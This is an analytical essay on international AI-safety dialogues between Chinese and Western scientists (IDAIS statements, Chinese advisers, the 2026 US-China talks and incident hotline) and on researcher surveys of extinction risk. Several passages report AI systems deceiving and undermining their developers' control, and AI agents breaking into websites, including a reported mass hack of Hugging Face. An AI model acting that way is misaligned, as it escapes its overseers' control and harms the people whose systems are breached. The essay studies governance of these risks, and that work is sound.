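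Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended and had already signed the statement, told the press there had been "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

### Venice and Shanghai

In Venice in September 2024 the group turned to institutions. The danger was still loss of control or malicious use, now of systems that might match or surpass human intelligence. The signatories supported this with a claim about expert opinion, that such systems would probably arrive within decades and that many experts thought them imminent. They asked for three things:

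- Agreements to prepare for emergencies. National safety authorities would register models, report incidents and draw up joint contingency plans.
- A framework in which developers whose models passed certain thresholds would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Engineers in other dangerous industries already do this.
- Independent research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its AI systems.

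The Venice text exists in two published versions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for safety research funding to grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The version reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) sets the target at a third. The standard of proof differs too. One version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, and the other requires a clear demonstration that the probability of harm is low. One is presumably an earlier draft. If so, the scientists were still bargaining over money and proof after they had agreed about the danger, much as the test ban experts bargained over inspections.

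The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was mostly about deception. The signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and they gave examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier IDAIS statements had treated the risks as largely in the future. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

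Experiments on AI systems gave scientists a better basis for agreement than forecasts did, because other laboratories can repeat them. Scientists can still disagree about what the results mean, since a model that deceives its testers in an artificial situation might behave differently in ordinary use. An experiment may therefore be stronger evidence that a model can deceive people than that it tends to.

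The signatories asked for rigorous evaluation and monitoring by developers, and for research into systems that are safe by design. They also asked for red lines that states could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. These lines would apply only to systems' behavior, whereas the Beijing list had also covered their capabilities.

### London and the turn to misuse

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four founders signed its London Declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. The title refers to preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm.

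This time the signatories were mainly concerned with people misusing AI. They predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and that attacks with biological weapons might follow somewhat later. They mentioned loss of control over AI only near the end, where they said governments should treat trouble in cyberspace as a warning about this and other risks.

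The evidence was more specific than in the earlier statements:

- AI systems could do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks.
- They could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser.
- In two years they had gone from well below experts with doctorates to above them at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments.
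- In controlled studies, AI had substantially improved people's plans for virology work compared with using the internet alone. By mid-2025 it could help non-experts with some steps in a laboratory.

The demands were also more practical. Governments should protect hospitals, power grids and water systems, and build their own capacity to test models. Governments and developers should together set legally backed thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release. Developers should give trusted defenders early access and check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities. Companies that make synthetic DNA should have to screen orders. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, needed particular care because nobody can recall them once they are released.

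The London account of cyberattacks, read literally, comes close to the fourth Beijing red line, but the signatories did not mention red lines or say whether any system had crossed this one. They had wanted to forbid a capability in 2024, but in 2026 they mostly wanted to control who could use it and how soon.

### New evidence or easier agreement?

The group had addressed misuse before. The Oxford statement put it first, and two of the five Beijing lines dealt wholly or partly with it. The change is only between the last two statements, since Shanghai was almost entirely about loss of control. Two documents are weak evidence of a trend, especially as organisers choose a theme for each meeting.

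New evidence came in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had limited. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that its arrival was apparently "a gamechanger" for American policy because of its security implications. A group meeting that April would have seemed out of touch if it had ignored cyberattacks.

But the evidence of deceptive behaviour remained, and the London text did not withdraw the Shanghai warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by other scientists and published three months after the London meeting, has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. New evidence explains the greater emphasis on cyberattacks better than it explains the much reduced emphasis on loss of control.

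Rival governments can easily agree that terrorists and criminals are a threat. Agreeing about loss of control is harder, because each government would have to accept that its own leading companies may be building something dangerous, and perhaps slow them down while the other side catches up. The 2026 Brookings report also dealt with non-state actors, so at least two dialogues took up the subject that year. This suggests that the subject was convenient, though both groups had seen the same news, which may also explain the overlap.

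The definition of "non-state actors" supports this reading. In English the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI. In Chinese it means actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a ministry would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. Neither version covers attacks by the two governments' own agencies, which are among the most capable in the world.

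Even so, the London demands for delays and checks on open-weight models would heavily burden Chinese developers, many of whom release their models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was less reliable than American ones at refusing to help make biological weapons.

Misuse also gives each country a reason to care about the other's safeguards, even if it distrusts the other's intentions, because an attacker can choose the weaker system. Suppose each country's safeguards have a 20% chance of failing against a determined group, independently. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If one country cuts its failure rate to 5% and the other does nothing, the chance falls only to 24%. If both cut their rates to 5%, it falls to about 10%.

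I think the new evidence explains most of the timing, and the ease of agreement explains why the text focused so narrowly on non-state actors. The London forecast has an advantage over the Oxford one because anybody will be able to check by the spring of 2027 whether it was right, whereas signatories lose little if a warning about the coming decades is wrong.

The two London versions also differ on the stakes. The English text mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese text mentions hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error and does not affect the demands. But it suggests that nobody checked the numbers closely in both languages, which is careless in a document meant to give two governments the same belief.

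### What rivals could work on together

Some safety research could help a rival build better weapons or steal secrets, so scientists who agree on the danger still have to work out what they can safely share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined how far joint work in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. A partner could, for example, hide a weakness in shared software.

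They concluded that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, ideally without seeing its secrets. Shared protocols include agreed procedures for handling an incident. Both sides can inspect a procedure in full before they adopt it, and a verification method is only useful if the rival understands it well enough to trust it.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. To test whether a model can help make a pathogen, experts have to know what useful help would look like, and a rival may learn some of this from a detailed test. The London signatories asked the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity for such tests, and did not propose joint ones. This was sensible, but countries that use separate tests can dispute each other's results, a problem the test ban scientists would have recognised.

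The first Singapore Consensus, which scientists from several countries including China and the United States drew up in 2025, argued more generally that some safety research gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, so rivals can share it as competing aircraft makers share safety information. The comparison is encouraging, but it makes sharing AI safety research look easier than it is. Aircraft makers lose business when any airliner crashes, and they don't usually have to worry that the safety information they share will help a rival country win a war.

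Bucknall and Siddiqui's work also came partly from people with a stake in its findings. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Bengio was a co-author. Their method does not depend on that stake, since a sceptical security official could ask the same questions about each project and reach a stricter verdict.

### Written assessments

Scientists have also tried to form a common view through published assessments. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in February 2026, reviews existing research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. IDAIS founders Yao, Zhang and Russell were among its advisers.

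The Singapore documents aim only to list the research that scientists think is most needed. They sort it into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Scientists can agree that a question is worth studying without agreeing on how great the danger is, so the list is weaker evidence of shared fear than an IDAIS statement.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country. They are to produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The nationality limit gives smaller countries a voice in the assessment. It also restricts Americans and Chinese to at most four seats between them, although their countries have most of the leading AI developers.

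A published assessment creates common belief differently from a private dialogue, because anyone can read it and each government knows that the other can too. If scientists from both countries have put their names to a finding, neither government can easily claim that the other side's experts have never accepted it. Readers can also follow the references and look for mistakes, and a minister's adviser doesn't have to rely on a colleague's memory of what a foreigner said in private.

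In private, a scientist can say which official he advises, which part of the public text he believes, and what his government would never accept. He can also change his mind without embarrassment. In 1962 Donald Brennan handed a Soviet physicist a drawing of a lock, an exchange he could hardly have put in an official report. Participants learn more in private, but everyone else has to trust their account of what was said.

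Researchers who write an assessment together also tend to settle on wording that all of them will sign. If half of them put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other half at 30%, they can all accept that the risk is "serious and uncertain". A leader who reads this learns that they agree on the wording, but not how worried either half is. A private conversation would reveal the difference in a few minutes.

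IDAIS combines private discussion with a published text, which makes it more useful than either alone. But its statements are short and contain demands on governments, so readers may take them for advocacy. The International AI Safety Report is more plausibly a neutral account of the evidence. A leader cannot learn from either the statements or the report whether a rival leader has read or believed them.

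### How representative the signatories are

The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* cover the first four statements.

| Statement | Signatories | Based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 |

The 106 signatures came from 58 people, 25 of them based in China. Six people are on all four lists: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, the two organisations that ran the meetings. Counting each statement as coming from a new group of experts would therefore exaggerate the agreement. Zhang is missing from the Venice list, although *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names him as a signatory there.

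The same caution applies to other appeals. In September 2025 a wider group of Nobel laureates, AI developers and others called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, without saying what the lines should be. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, many of them, including Zhang and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had already signed the earlier statement that listed specific lines.

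Publicity has also made the agreement look newer than it was. Gardels called Venice the first consensus of leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Oxford signatories had used the same phrase a year earlier. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* presents the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the Oxford signatories had already asked for this.

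The signatories are eminent. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Several Chinese signatories had direct knowledge of the industry or of official policy. The head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, signed in Shanghai. On the American side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

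But the lists have large gaps. The first four include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and no serving military officers, whereas the Soviet side of the Doty group's 1967 Moscow meeting included generals. The two most famous Western signatories, Bengio and Hinton, work in Canada, which is not the rival that Beijing worries about. Prominent sceptics are also missing, such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed the fear that AI will escape human control. Surveys show that AI researchers are divided over how likely disaster is.

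Organisers tend to invite people who are worried, so the lists of signatories cannot show how common the worry is. Suppose China and the United States each have 1,000 senior AI researchers, and only 5% in each country fear losing control of AI. Organisers who knew whom to ask could still find 100 people to sign a statement, three times as many as signed in Shanghai.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about these risks to a small group of scientists. The Soviet scientists who argued against missile defence in the 1960s were also a small group, and such a group can matter if it has the right members. But the wider public debate does not always follow the same priorities. Consultations for a United Nations dialogue in 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer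 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put building countries' AI capacity ahead of it.

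## 2023 to 2026: how AI warnings reached Beijing and Washington

Several of the Chinese scientists who signed warnings about extreme AI risks were already advising their government, and some of their language later appeared in speeches by President Xi Jinping. American scientists had no comparable access to President Trump. His administration took up the subject with Beijing in 2026, when new models could break into the computers of banks and power companies, and it put the Treasury in charge of the talks.

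### The Chinese advisers

Academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China, according to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about the country's AI safety debate. Xue Lan, who runs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, has the clearest official role. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

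Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the same committee and has given some of the bluntest warnings. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said at the same briefing that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to press the stop button. Ambassadors normally speak on instructions, so Zeng is unlikely to have persuaded Zhang that day. The Foreign Ministry had either heard such arguments from its experts before or had its own reasons to make them.

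Andrew Yao has the most prestige. Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024, and that July Yao told a large AI conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". The letter shows that Xi respected Yao as a scientist, but not that he had heard or agreed with Yao's warnings. Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, which gave him influence abroad but no formal standing in Beijing.

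These men had help from Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. In 2019 she had led the drafting of AI principles that included keeping AI controllable. She also already knew what a computer scientist would have had to learn, which was how to present a foreign idea to Chinese officials.

Company leaders had more direct access to China's leadership than the scientists did. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The leadership wanted AI to revive economic growth, so DeepSeek's success was good news, while the scientists were warning about the dangers of the same technology.

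### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States, raised the subject. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward for the role of national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

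The outcome was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Xue's institute and a Shanghai research institute presented at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Fu Ying described the association in a newspaper article on 12 February, although MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates its founding to June 2025. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders. It brings together universities, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry.

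The association had little power. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and grown to more than 100 people. Some of the association's members test AI models, but the association mainly represents China in meetings with foreigners. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, an order the Chinese name reverses. Fu said the association had the government's support but did not make clear which department had given it.

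Singer and colleagues call the founding a significant victory for the worried experts, but think the government backed them mainly to take part in international discussions. This looks more like mimicking than persuasion, in the terms Johnston used for China's arms control policy. Other countries had safety institutes, so China needed a body to send to their meetings. The experts still gained an official platform, which they could use to argue for more at home.

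Chinese companies adopted another foreign idea in much the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to set risk thresholds above which they would take protective measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. An industry alliance guided by the Chinese industry ministry then wrote its own version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This is good evidence that ideas from the international meetings reached Chinese industry, though a company can sign a promise without changing how it builds its models.

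### From the advisers' words to Xi's

Official Chinese texts became more specific about losing control of AI over five years.

| Date | Text | What it said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the committee that Xue chaired | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership | China should set up a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations |
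| February 2025 | Paper at the association's launch | Governments and scientists should set early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| April 2025 | Report of a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policy body | AI brings "unprecedented risks". China needs technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Countries must "forestall loss of control", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI always under human control |

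Xi used almost the same words about human control in 2026 as Xue's committee had used five years earlier. The committee's authorship of the 2021 text is documented, but it is an inference that Xi took the phrase from it. The phrase would also appeal to a government that favors broad control, and China's early AI rules were mainly about stopping chatbots and recommendation systems from spreading politically unwelcome material.

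The overlap between the association's paper and the Politburo's report two months later may also reflect the paper's influence, but more likely both drew on the same advisers. Two months is a short time for an idea to get from a side event in Paris to the top of the Party. Governments also prescribe monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, and the Third Plenum had listed AI alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, so an official could have written that part of the report without knowing anything about AI.

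Singer and colleagues said only that the group "may be" influencing the leadership. They proposed to judge its influence by how seriously top leaders engaged with the most dangerous AI systems, and by whether concrete commitments followed. The group has done well on the first measure, since Li Qiang called for a global framework at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 and Xi warned there about loss of control a year later. The evidence on the second is weaker, because Xi listed the laws and warning systems that countries need, but listing them does not impose them on Chinese developers.

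MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the danger of superhuman AI, collected many of these statements to show that Beijing wants to cooperate, so its selection favours that conclusion. China also has a strategic reason to call for restraint, because the country behind in a race gains if everybody slows down. A leader who feared AI would probably accept sacrifices at home too. China has imposed binding rules on its companies over political content, but the promises that seventeen of them have made on extreme risks are voluntary.

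Still, the Chinese warnings came too early for the events of 2026 to have caused them. Zhang Jun spoke of runaway AI in 2023, and the Politburo's study session took place a year before Claude Mythos alarmed Western governments. The scientists had been making the case throughout this period, from posts where they could be heard. This is the best evidence of their influence on either government.

### Who receives warnings in Washington

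Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. The following month Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration was not looking for warnings, but the government still had a technical office that could judge them, because the center kept many of the institute's functions.

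The most important recipient of these warnings now is Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side in AI talks with China. The Treasury had a practical reason to care, because a model that finds software flaws can be used to rob a bank. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May 2026 the Treasury was helping the eleven largest banks repair weaknesses in their systems and planned to do the same for smaller ones. Bessent expected models from Google and OpenAI to make jumps similar to that of Mythos. He said the government was consulting those two companies and Anthropic, and called them "very good partners".

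The documented route to Bessent therefore runs through the companies that build the systems. Safety researchers on their staff, such as Anthropic's Sam Bowman, an IDAIS signatory, may have shaped what the companies told the Treasury, but this is an inference. The companies know more about their newest models than any outsider does. They also have products to sell and rivals to keep up with, so an official who hears only from them will have trouble telling warnings from marketing. On missile defence, Kennedy had a science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, with no commercial interest in the weapons.

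Independent scientists have found it easier to reach politicians outside the administration. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of the existential threat from AI, with Zeng and Xue among the speakers. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented. Soviet scientists of the 1960s mostly had to rely on American colleagues to make their case to American politicians. Zeng and Xue, both Chinese government advisers, could speak directly and in public to a senator, though Sanders had no part in the negotiations with Beijing.

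In Congress, too, a company's warning can get more attention than a university's. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of losing control to superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

The unofficial dialogues were better connected to the previous administration than to the present one, if Brookings is right about its own role in preparing the Geneva meeting of May 2024. To affect the present talks, a Track II report has to reach the Treasury, where officials must divide their attention between AI and trade issues such as tariffs and soybeans.

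### The official talks

The table sets out the main official steps and what connects each of them to the scientists.

| Date | Official step | Evidence of the scientists' part |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The two governments discuss AI in Geneva | Documented, though by Brookings, which ran one side of the unofficial dialogue |
| November 2024 | Xi and President Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons | Inference, because the same dialogue dealt with AI in national security |
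| May 2026 | Bessent announces plans for a safety protocol at the Beijing summit | Weak, because Bessent pointed to new models and the American lead |
| September 2026 | The governments agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Inference, because the IDAIS scientists had asked for incident reports and joint contingency plans in 2024 |
| November 2026 | Xi and Trump agree orally on human involvement in military decisions | Inference, because it resembles the Chinese advisers' language about human control |

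The agreement of November 2024 was narrow but valuable. Neither leader had much to gain from letting software decide whether to fire nuclear missiles, and each could tell his generals that the other had made the same promise. However, the agreement included no way for either side to check the other's compliance.

In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was in the lead, and he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His worry about AI was therefore partly a worry about China, and Beijing could not share that part.

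The first round of the new dialogue was held in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions it in one sentence at the end of a report on trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Bessent then said the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen and set up an emergency hotline. According to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the aim was to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance on the internet.

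Xi and Trump approved the dialogue and the hotline at their Washington summit later that week, and both governments said the next round would be in November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it was at least a year ahead and that he did not want to open up its AI to China. He added that "they want to stop our progress" because the United States was leading. A leader who sees calls for caution as attempts to stop his country's progress will discount them, even if the scientists behind them are sincere.

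Bessent was warmer about cooperation in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's released text. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries.

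Exchanging test methods would go further than the London signatories had asked for in April. Bessent did not say how the governments would keep dangerous details out of the exchange.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he would oppose any "globalist regulation". Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI.

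The military understanding covers much more than the one on nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker, because neither government put it in a written statement and the account of it comes from one American official. What counts as involvement is also unclear. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision, but he may have no real chance to change it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless rules set out which decisions humans must make. He thought concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war were still lacking. Scientists and retired officers could work on such scenarios in private without waiting for the two governments.

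The governments were competing throughout. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* notes that on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Preparations for the next AI dialogue went ahead under the trade talks, and on 21 November 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. The newspaper called the September round the first, so Geneva apparently does not count as part of the new series.

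### What the incident channel could change

The channel deals with a danger that did not exist in this form during the Cold War. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station by mistake, Beijing might take it for an attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his article and an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement would define an incident and specify who would answer at each end. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, likewise found that the September announcement had not settled this.

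An invented example shows why the definition matters. Chinese officials find foreign AI agents in a power station and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe Washington would report 80% of accidents through the channel and would falsely report an accident in 40% of attacks. If Washington reports an accident, the chance that it was an attack falls from 50% to 33%, but if Washington reports nothing, the chance rises to 75%.

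Suppose that a caller must also hand over the laboratory's records, which are hard to fake, so that only 10% of attacks come with a convincing false report. A call then lowers the chance that the incident was an attack to 11%, which might be enough to prevent retaliation, but silence raises it to 82%. If the two governments disagree about what they must report, an honest government may stay silent about an incident it considers minor, and the other will take the silence as a sign of an attack. A channel with unclear reporting rules could therefore make a crisis worse.

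In October 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, discussed the agenda for the November AI dialogue between China and the United States in 玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么. It said the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They should then decide, it said, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. It argued that without such reports nobody would have the record of cases needed to understand how the risks were changing.

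AI scientists have expertise on these questions. The account draws on conversations with leading participants in the Track II dialogue between the two countries, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, who thought his state could move before Washington did. It also draws on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. This shows that somebody close to official opinion was listening to the unofficial network, but not that the negotiators took their agenda from it.

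### Why the governments began to talk

New cyber capabilities best explain the change in Washington. The administration mocked worries about safety in February 2025, but by May 2026, about a month after Mythos appeared, it was planning a protocol with China. Bessent discussed the model by name, and his department was dealing with its consequences for banks. Independent scientists had been warning of such attacks since at least 2023, without visible effect on this administration. Their warnings may have helped officials recognise the danger, but Mythos itself did more to persuade them.

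Accidents with AI agents help explain the form of the agreement. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents. An incident channel is an obvious response to such accidents, and Bessent mentioned runaway agents when he described the talks in September. But he had announced the safety protocol in May, so any accidents after that cannot explain why the two governments started talking about AI.

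Company leaders probably had more influence than academics in Washington, though they did not all want the same thing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were advising the government on dangerous capabilities. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, and his company wanted to sell chips to China. Attendance at a summit is therefore poor evidence that someone was warning the leaders about AI.

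Trade bargaining explains who conducted the talks, and perhaps why they produced an agreement in September. The Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, and a hotline was an easy result for both leaders to announce. It came alongside tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. The link to trade could also harm the AI talks. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) describes the truce as fragile and due to expire in January. If it collapses, the officials responsible for the AI channel will also be fighting over rare earths and farm exports.

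The military talks could continue even if the trade negotiators stopped speaking to each other. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two armed forces held their fourth meeting on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November. Officers could discuss military AI there, but they would probably know less about why an AI agent had misbehaved.

The scientists seem to have had a modest effect on Beijing and very little on the Trump administration. In China they wrote one of the early official texts, won support for a new body and kept warning about losing control of AI until the country's leader was giving the same warning. In Washington the administration acted after the danger had become a problem for American banks, and it relied on the companies for advice. Without the scientists, the two governments would probably still have begun talks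 in 2026, but they might have been less sure what to put on the agenda.

American interest in the talks may also be temporary. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve them. Chan's reasoning and Bessent's remark in May both imply that Washington would become less willing to talk as China caught up, just when both countries would have systems capable of causing a disaster.

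## How AI researchers' position differs from the nuclear scientists'

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear arms control for people who wanted to limit military AI. Norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Complex systems have accidents that nobody foresees, so a promise to keep humans in control protects people less than it seems to.

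Maas's warning about accidents has held up best. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The oral understanding between Xi and Trump about human involvement in military decisions would not prevent such accidents. Maas's hopes for expert communities seem less well founded, since the scientists were probably only one of several causes of the ABM Treaty. He was also writing about military systems, whereas the models that alarmed governments in 2026 came from commercial companies.

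### A danger that researchers dispute

Physicists could measure a nuclear explosion, so American and Soviet scientists did not argue about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. They argued about how to tell underground tests from earthquakes, whether decoys would defeat missile defenses, and how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. AI researchers disagree about whether people are likely to lose control of AI.

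AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

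| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one way that AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be a more likely cause of extinction than AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The same paper cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

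*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the next survey in the series, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and their median answer to the first question had risen to 10%. They disagreed on a remedy, with 34% saying a faster pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic and 34% saying a slower one would.

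*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, gives a much calmer picture. In the summer of 2024, the UCL team asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. The team criticises AI Impacts for treating respondents as if they could predict the future. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent computer scientist, declined to take an AI Impacts survey because of the outlook he saw in its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in the organisation's *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings.

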